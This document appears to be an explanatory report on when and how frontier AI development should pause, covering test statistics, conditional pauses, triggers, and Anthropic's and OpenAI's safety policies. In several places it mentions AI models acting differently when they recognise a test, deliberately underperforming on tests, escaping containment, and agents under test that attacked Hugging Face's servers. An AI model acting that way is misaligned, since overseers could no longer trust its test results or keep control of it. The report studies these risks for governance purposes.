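Developers could use several tests. Four independent tests as good as the original would bring the figure to 0.11%, and five would bring it to 0.03%, though about 23% of controllable systems would fail at least one of the five. But the tests would probably not be independent, because a system that behaves well when it recognises a test may pass all five for that reason.

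The risk that remains after a test also depends on how many candidates were uncontrollable to begin with. If half were, 24% of those that passed the original test would be uncontrollable. If only 1% were, 0.3% of those that passed would be. Two people can therefore agree about a test and its result but disagree about whether to go ahead, because they started from different estimates.

They may also disagree about the limit. Going ahead with every system that passes means accepting 30 uncontrollable systems to get 855 controllable ones. That is worthwhile only if one uncontrollable system is less than 28.5 times as bad as going without one controllable system. Setting the limit at 0.1% amounts to treating an uncontrollable system as 999 times as bad.

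Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, would presumably choose a very high ratio. She thinks the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule compared with those of too little, and doubts that people would forget to restart something so valuable. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. wolajacy also thinks a pause might be hard to reverse, because the investment behind AI depends on momentum. On those assumptions, the ratio could be quite low, and developers should go ahead on weaker evidence.

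### Pausing on a condition or pausing now

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, compared the main options in 2023, when campaigners wanted to stop at the level of GPT-4:

- Full steam ahead, in which companies build as fast as they can. Shah thought this would drastically increase the risk of extinction.
- Iterative deployment, in which companies release systems, watch for harm and fix what they find. Shah preferred this, because people could notice many problems before they became catastrophic.
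- A conditional pause, in which capabilities stop advancing once a system reaches a certain level of risk in standard tests. Work resumes when the developer has enough evidence that the harm will not happen. Shah thought this much better than iterative deployment.
- An unconditional temporary pause, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. Shah thought this clearly worse than a conditional pause, and was unsure whether it beat iterative deployment.
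- An unconditional permanent pause, which also covers research on algorithms and better chips. Shah tentatively thought some forms of this would be the best outcome of all, but did not consider them realistic.

Shah's conditional pause shifts the burden of proof to the developer once a test shows danger. Development continues until that point, then stops until the developer shows that the danger is under control.

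His main reason for waiting was that safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a later pause would be more useful to them. He also expected support for a pause to grow with the evidence of risk, which would make a later pause longer. He added that most people can agree not to build a very dangerous system, while a fixed ban requires companies to give up something they are already doing. He granted that a fixed ban is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late.

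A conditional pause could fail if a model escaped during training or testing, or if it deliberately did badly on the tests. Shah expected both to be extremely difficult, probably too difficult for a human in the model's position. He thought a model had a negligible chance of doing either before autonomy tests triggered the pause. The attack on Hugging Face makes that estimate harder to accept. Breaking out of a test environment and into another company's servers is different from stealing one's own weights, but it happened at the stage when a conditional pause depends on containment.

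Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, want to stop much earlier. They argue that no one can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a pause that waits for signs of danger may start too late. By then the dangerous model would already exist, and limiting training would no longer be enough. A model that could do much of AI research would be a particular problem because it could speed up the search for algorithms that need fewer chips.

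They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that many. They chose a low figure because, they admit, nobody knows what scale is dangerous. Shah had already replied to another critic that a limit on size is also a guess about where danger begins.

OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports both sides. The company recognised the possible danger only once it had a version of the model to test, which is the kind of late discovery MIRI worries about. But it did so before release and paused some of the work, which is roughly what Shah hoped would happen.

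*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses the timing problem mathematically. Let λ(u) be the risk per month at time u, and let c be the highest monthly risk people will accept. A pause that starts at time t is too late to keep the risk within this limit throughout if λ(u) exceeded c at any moment before t.

In this model, the risk falls gradually during the pause. After v months it is w·e^(−mv), where w is the risk at the start of the pause and m is the rate at which research adds protection. Since the risk is highest at the start, w must also be no higher than c. The pause must last long enough to keep the risk below c after development resumes, but end before the developer has used up its lead over rivals.

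A developer that cannot measure λ cannot carry out even the first of these checks, just as Häggström's driver in the fog cannot see the edge of the cliff. Westover adds that even a driver who can see the edge shouldn't wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

MIRI's argument is strong against a pause that waits for clear proof of danger, but weaker against one with a generous safety margin, which is what Shah had in mind. The disagreement is then about how wide the margin must be, and a wide enough margin would have meant stopping some time ago.

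### Is control impossible in principle?

Shah and MIRI both allow that developers might one day show that a system is safe, but Yampolskiy does not. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. It concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can at best build "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. Yampolskiy considers anything less than 100% insufficient when human survival is at stake.

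Hunt and Yampolskiy later gave a short version of the argument. To control a system, people need to explain and predict its choices, and to verify those explanations and predictions. They cannot explain why today's models make particular decisions, and they would need to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict exactly what it would do.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk into premises, reconstructs a different version of the argument, from Yampolskiy. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as the system modified itself, and that people would get no second chance after a mistake.

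If Yampolskiy is right, both burdens of proof lead to a permanent ban. Uncontrollability has already been proven, so "stop if shown uncontrollable" applies now, and nobody can ever meet the condition for ending "stop until shown controllable". The ban need not cover all AI, though. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that partial control of other systems is likely in some situations.

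One objection is that the proof covers much less than the conclusion. According to the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), the proof shows that perfect control is impossible in degenerate cases that involve self-reference. For example, a system can neither follow nor ignore an order to disobey without contradiction. But nobody needs a system that can follow such orders. The survey calls for more research on looser forms of control, in which the system has some freedom to interpret what people want.

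Another objection is that complete certainty is the wrong standard. Hunt and Yampolskiy themselves point out that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs. A rule against any remaining risk would also have stopped the 1945 bomb test, since the scientists found the danger extraordinarily unlikely, not impossible. Small risks do add up, however. If each new system had an independent 0.1% chance of being uncontrollable, the chance of at least one uncontrollable system among a thousand would be 63%. That supports Yampolskiy's demand for a very high standard over the long run, but does not show that the standard is impossible to meet.

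Yudkowsky made a more general objection, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design, including ones nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky says that he has only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that impossibility has been mathematically proven. He later wrote, with Soares, one of the best-known books against building superintelligence, so a person can want to stop without believing that control is impossible. They limit the book's claim to systems built with anything like current techniques.

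*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a more formal barrier, proving that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety for every safe system. The paper also points out that developers would need many examples of rare disasters to train a system to avoid them, and few exist. These are serious difficulties for anyone who has to verify an arbitrary system. Engineers can sometimes avoid the first by choosing designs that are easy to check, such as the tic-tac-toe program. Current frontier models are not easy to check, which is a good reason to halt until someone finds a better design or a better way of checking, though it doesn't prove that nobody will.

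### Whether the condition can be checked without building the system

Nobody can meet the condition in "stop until shown controllable" if only tests on the finished system can show that it is controllable and the rule forbids finishing it. Shah made this objection in a footnote to his comparison, arguing that a demand for proof of safety before training either amounts to an unconditional pause or leads companies to lie.

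The physicists of 1945 were able to check their condition without setting off a bomb because they had a theory of the reaction they feared. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will do, and experience with smaller models is a poor substitute if the UN panel is right that success with today's systems gives no assurance about more capable ones. So the claim that developers must build a frontier model to show that it is controllable is probably right at present.

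People can often tell that a developer is not ready to control a new model before that model exists. They can check whether the sandbox leaks, whether anyone is running the monitors and whether an intruder can reach the weights. OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning during the July tests, and an outsider with access to its systems could have found that out before the tests began. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and a series of security failures at AI companies are already enough evidence that development at full speed is unsafe.

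Building also happens in steps. A developer can train a model without giving it tools, study it, and then decide whether to let it run code, reach the internet or help with research. "Stop until shown controllable" could apply to each step separately, with each one requiring evidence from the one before. That makes the rule workable, but it means accepting the risk of the steps along the way, including testing, as when agents taking part in a test attacked Hugging Face.

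### What would make Anthropic stop

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gave three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added to the last reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is an unusually demanding version of "stop if shown uncontrollable". Anthropic would stop if it concluded that there is no safe way to build AI at all, but not if it concluded only that it had no safe way to build its next model. Yudkowsky's point about counterexamples applies, because an escape, a failed test or a deceptive model would show only that one way of building AI had failed. A proof like Yampolskiy's would satisfy the condition if Anthropic accepted it, but Yampolskiy published his in 2020 and Amodei still believes the opposite.

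Amodei's view that the risk depends on the builders' choices is reasonable, but it makes the condition even harder to meet. Someone who holds it will tend to treat bad news about a model as a reason to build the next one differently, and it is unclear how much bad news would be a reason not to build one at all. Amodei attached no test, deadline or outside judge to the promise.

Evidence could satisfy a narrower condition, such as "we would stop if we did not know how to keep the next model under control", without proving anything about AI in general. For example, Anthropic's researchers might repeatedly fail to remove a dangerous tendency, the company's monitors might miss sabotage that staff had planted to test them, or independent evaluators might reject its safety case.

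Lifland, replying directly to Amodei's sentence, reverses the burden of proof. He would stop development of superintelligent AI until people know with high confidence how to make it safe, and he does not think they are just a year or two away from that, even with AI speeding up safety research. If he is right, his rule would halt development for years, while Amodei's would let Anthropic continue for as long as it believed that a safe way existed.

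## What would start a halt and what would end it

A conditional halt needs a trigger, which is an observation that would stop the work, and a condition for resuming it. Both are hard to choose, and an early trigger has to rely on weaker evidence than a late one. Amodei did not say what observation would make Anthropic stop.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | When it acts | How a developer could avoid it | What it stops |
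|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a limit | Before the run starts | Use better algorithms, or hide or split runs | Training |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Once some version of the model exists | Test weakly, or train the model to pass | Release, further training or both |
| An incident | After something has gone wrong | Fail to look for incidents, or keep quiet about them | Whatever the company or government decides |
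| No adequate safety case | Before any step that requires one | Write a persuasive but weak case, or find a lenient reviewer | That step, which could be training or release |
| Faster AI research | During the speed-up, often months late | Choose a convenient baseline or set of benchmarks | Research, if the rule requires a stop |

A compute limit can apply before a training run starts because the developer already knows roughly how large the run will be. But compute measures effort rather than danger, and a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation for the same result. Two years after governments adopted MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations, a run just below it could achieve what took nine times as many operations when the limit was adopted. After about 15 months, a developer could stay under the limit and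 still match DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that amount. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until the model has been built. Developers may also test a different model from the one people end up using. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) points out that outsiders audited a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. In some tests, the tester tries to bring out the behaviour people fear. The paper compares these to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities in order to study them. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of this kind.

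A worrying result may halt research or only restrict a release, depending on the rule attached to it. For example, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, while Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview but continued developing its successors.

An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score, but someone has to notice and report it. IFP says that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. Even with perfect reporting, an incident is a useful trigger only if people can still act afterwards, so waiting for one is a poor way to guard against an irreversible loss of control, though a good way to learn from smaller failures.

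Under a rule that requires a safety case, work stops by default, so nothing has to go wrong first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something like this for the whole industry: at each level of danger, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had moved away from fixed tests in 2024, partly because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It acknowledges in the policy that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and prefers to have third parties judge. Those judges may still need the developer's help. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with some of the evidence behind its claims.

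### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which the policy defines as double the normal rate.

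In the policy's example of a doubled rate of progress, a developer in a normal year might use three times as much compute and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

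Anthropic must compare the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Version 3.4 clarified that AI does not cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the rate. Anthropic would not count this, because progress might just continue at the same pace. That makes sense in a test for runaway progress but is less useful in a test for control, since a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without getting any faster. The policy has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage the work they do.

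#### Measuring it in practice

The threshold has been hard to apply. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 5 model did not cross it, and in August the company estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

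METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup might decide whether research stops, but its range is very wide. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.4 would mean a 22-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 2.9 would mean a gain of more than 580-fold.

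Outsiders cannot easily narrow it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

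On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration can trigger the policy earlier, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but the public then has to rely on forecasts it hasn't seen.

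Better measurements may help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its computing power. These measure the research directly, before it produces new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes benchmarks less useful.

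Crossing Anthropic's detailed threshold for faster research did not start a halt. It mostly triggers more monitoring. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company then commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from the models. The policy requires a delay only in certain situations that depend on what rivals are doing.

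### Moving resources instead of stopping

IFP proposes a stronger response that would still leave no chips or researchers idle. In its "if-then" version of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, making models safer or making society more resilient.

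Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not think current automation justifies putting the plan into effect. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, to write guidelines in advance, because officials might otherwise respond to a sudden jump with something crude, such as a ban on data centres. A threshold could also make compromise easier, because people who doubt that automation will speed up AI research much can accept a limit they never expect companies to reach.

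Moving resources may slow dangerous research less than it seems, though, because customers' payments can fund the next round of research and some safety work makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of training models on human feedback, which improves both safety and capability. They suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety research during a pause, or capping the capability gains it may produce.

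IFP's plan also works better against some dangers than others. If progress is too fast for people to review each new model, moving researchers to other work directly helps. But if a company has lost control of a particular model, giving that model a different job leaves it running, and someone would still have to take away its access or shut it down.

### Coordinated pausing

A trigger at one company does nothing about a rival that is about to build a similar model. Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme to deal with this in five steps:

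1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses all further training of that model. It also pauses the development and deployment of similar models, restricts access to those already on the market and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. Other developers take similar measures where appropriate.
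5. Work resumes once the models reach a certain level of safety.

The scheme therefore stops training as well as release. Alaga and Schuett also wanted developers to stop publishing research, and thought they should arguably stop doing it too.

They describe four versions, which pause the same activities but give different people the power to enforce the pause and to end it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
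|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | Other developers and contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor, under contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because a single developer that ignored it could cause severe harm. A contract between developers would be stronger, but a company might pay the penalty and carry on. The contract might also break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. They think a mutual auditor offers the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually.

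Companies could misuse any pausing scheme that works. A leading developer might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing and protection for whistleblowers as partial remedies. A harder problem is that they leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and which models count as "similar". In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is much harder to agree on what "sufficiently" means.

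OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 resembled the first two steps. Under the full scheme, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others would then have had to stop work on similar models. No such agreement existed, and OpenAI decided for itself when to restart.

### Why a higher threshold leaves less time

A developer that obeys the rules and has good tests can safely work quite close to a dangerous level of capability, but one that breaks the rules may need only a short time to reach that level from there.

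The designers of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. The time Iran would need to get that material is called the breakout time. For AI, the equivalent is the time a violator would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

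The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a better model helps its developer build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Put the dangerous level at 100 on an invented scale, and suppose that a violator starting from 60 would need 24 months to reach it. At a steady pace, a violator starting from 80 would need 12 months. If the pace instead rises in proportion to the level already reached, the violator would need about 10.5 months from 80 and 5 from 90. With a cap at 80, a government that needed a year to detect the violation and act would then be about six weeks too late, even if nothing below 100 was dangerous in itself.

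Nobody knows the real curve, so a cautious government might aim for an estimated two or three years to be fairly sure of getting one year. Because today's models already speed up research, that could mean deleting the weights of the most capable ones as well as banning their successors. Even then, a violator could start from the best model whose weights are public. Tighter limits on chips would slow a violator, if governments could verify them. Governments might also have to lower the cap during the halt if someone leaked a better algorithm.

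This is a strong argument for setting a moratorium's threshold well below the dangerous level. It applies less to a single company's promise to halt, because stopping early does not lengthen the breakout time if rivals have equally good models.

### Two pauses in biology

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried about what the altered bacteria might do if they infected people, although no accident had happened. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues asked only for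 careful thought about a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria.

The trigger was a plausible danger that nobody had yet ruled out, which is much like lacking a safety case. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later reported that scientists everywhere complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. They wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. The scientists agreed on how to contain the research without having shown that it was harmless. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

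Scientists complied less reliably once the work became valuable. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified.

#### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory route. It asked researchers who already had federal funding or used private money to stop voluntarily.

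The argument had begun three years earlier, when scientists made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. The government acted after a series of accidents at its own laboratories in the summer of 2014, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment. An incident can therefore create the political will for a halt without helping to identify which research should stop.

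Because the government controlled the funding, it could directly enforce the pause on new grants, but it still had to decide which experiments the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that the pause initially halted 21 projects and that NIH later exempted 10 of them. In 2016, NIH decided that some coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, and its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. NIH added its own condition that work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Even a precise limit like this is of little use unless the people running the experiment report results promptly. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to do so with a relevant result, which EcoHealth disputed.

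The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after a study of the risks and benefits and advice from an expert board. It replaced the pause with a process for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. As with recombinant DNA, research resumed under supervision, without proof that it was safe.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both pauses covered a short list of experiments that biologists could describe in advance, and other biology research continued. An AI developer can't easily leave out the dangerous part of a training run, because the same general abilities can make a model both useful and dangerous.

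Biologists could develop weakened bacteria without doing the experiments they had put off. AI researchers can build better sandboxes and monitors during a halt, but they may need a more capable model to test whether these would contain it. Unlike bacteria, that model might also try to escape or help design its successor.

Most of the scientists involved depended on public grants, and in 1974 there was hardly any industry built on recombinant DNA. Frontier AI companies have private money and paying customers, so withholding grants would not stop them. The two pauses show that scientists can stop a narrow line of research and later restart it, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole industry would do so.

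### When work could resume

Some triggers also suggest how a halt should end. If work stopped because the developer had no safety case, it can resume when the developer has a good one. But nobody can undo an incident, so the developer would instead have to find the cause and show that it had fixed it.

If a company halts research because progress has sped up past a threshold, the halt itself would soon bring the pace back below that threshold. If that were enough to end the halt, research would restart with the same models and speed up as before. The condition for resuming has to be something else, such as evidence that people can review and control new models at the faster pace.

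After a failed capability test, a developer could retrain its model until it just passed the same test, without making it much safer. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest setting a higher standard for resuming than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. They expect the decision to resume to involve judgement whatever the standard. They also expect that other developers, left to themselves, would want to restart before the developer whose model had failed.

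A fixed end date, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, avoids arguments about whether developers have met a condition, but it ends the halt even if nobody has learned anything. If the halt instead depends on a condition with no date, it could last indefinitely because nobody may be able to meet the condition. One compromise is to set a date for review and continue the halt unless the reviewers approve the next step.

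That next step could be very large. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers go on improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ends. To estimate the size of the jump using the numbers in Anthropic's policy, suppose a halt stopped large training runs for two years while developers tripled both their available compute and the efficiency of their algorithms each year. The first run afterwards could be equivalent to using 81 times the compute of the last run before the halt. Regulators could instead allow a ninefold increase first, equivalent to one normal year of growth, and require developers to test the resulting model before going further.

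## What AI companies have promised to stop

Most triggers in force today are ones AI companies have set for themselves. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. Each company writes its own policy, judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and can change the rules. Some have promised to stop developing a dangerous model, while others have promised only not to release it.

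### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause both development and deployment. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise therefore covered training even if the model was never released.

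Anthropic described the lower sets of safeguards in detail and put the stricter of them into effect in May 2025. It left the higher sets largely undefined because it could not easily say what models several generations away would need. A pause was most likely at those higher levels, so the company had promised to stop unless it met requirements it had not yet written.

The policy also had an exception for competition, in a footnote. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Under the second version, it might do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards could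 trigger this exception, but many readers still took the pause to be binding.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain at least that level of protection for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from any model able to replace a junior researcher. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, also on 24 February, but that does not necessarily mean the model prompted the change.

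Instead of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. The reports cover internal models if they add significantly to the risk from public ones. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

#### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped to build safeguards and other companies did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

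Anthropic also thought the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous test results made this problem worse. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. The company says it introduced the relevant safeguards anyway in such cases, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

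Anthropic added that it might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". This is an odd reason to drop a promise to pause, because a promise to stop if safeguards are not ready is meant for exactly the case in which nobody can build them. It justifies dropping the promise only when combined with the argument that pausing would make things worse because of competition.

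#### Whether it broke a promise

Some people complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that the new version's biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others objected that the old commitment had been stronger than Anthropic was now suggesting.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report in which it found the risk too high but justified going ahead would not get the same reaction.

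But Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, since no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, though, and they thought it could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals. They added that if, as Anthropic argues, only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

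Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but it supports part of the critics' complaint. If well-informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, its promise offered much less protection than it appeared to, during years when other companies were modelling their policies on it.

### What now depends on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's new policy contains competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to act only if rivals do the same or if the competitive situation allows it. According to GovAI, Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The requirement to delay development also applies only in some competitive situations. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

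The old policy also took rivals into account, but it had the opposite default when Anthropic could not tell how good its rivals' safeguards were or how close they were to catching up. The strict requirements stayed in force in that case, because the exception applied only if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, the requirements do not come into force without evidence that others have adopted them or that Anthropic is clearly ahead. Outsiders can rarely see much of a company's internal safeguards, so the default may determine the outcome in many real cases.

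GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments that do not depend on rivals.

#### The June 2026 statement

Anthropic discussed pausing again in a June 2026 essay from its in-house research institute. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, but it did not commit to this. The expectation also assumed that there would already be systems to confirm that developers around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that a bad actor could not use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

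Anthropic also considered a pause by a single company in the essay. That could happen immediately, but Anthropic thought it would achieve much less, because it would change who led without starting the wider discussion that a pause is meant to allow.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same month, and had released Mythos 5.2 by November. These releases did not contradict the statement, since its conditions had not been met, but they invite the criticism that a company worried enough to discuss a pause kept releasing stronger models. The statement is weak because Anthropic can keep repeating it while releasing models until someone builds the checking systems. The institute promised to help build them, and its progress would be better evidence of the company's intentions than the statement.

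On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced it had paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

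OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For all three kinds, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

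That is a promise to stop building, but the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The halt lasts until the company has *specified* the safeguards, which could mean only writing them down. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written plan alone should not allow work to continue for long. OpenAI also sets the standard itself. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the sections on safeguards for not stating how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

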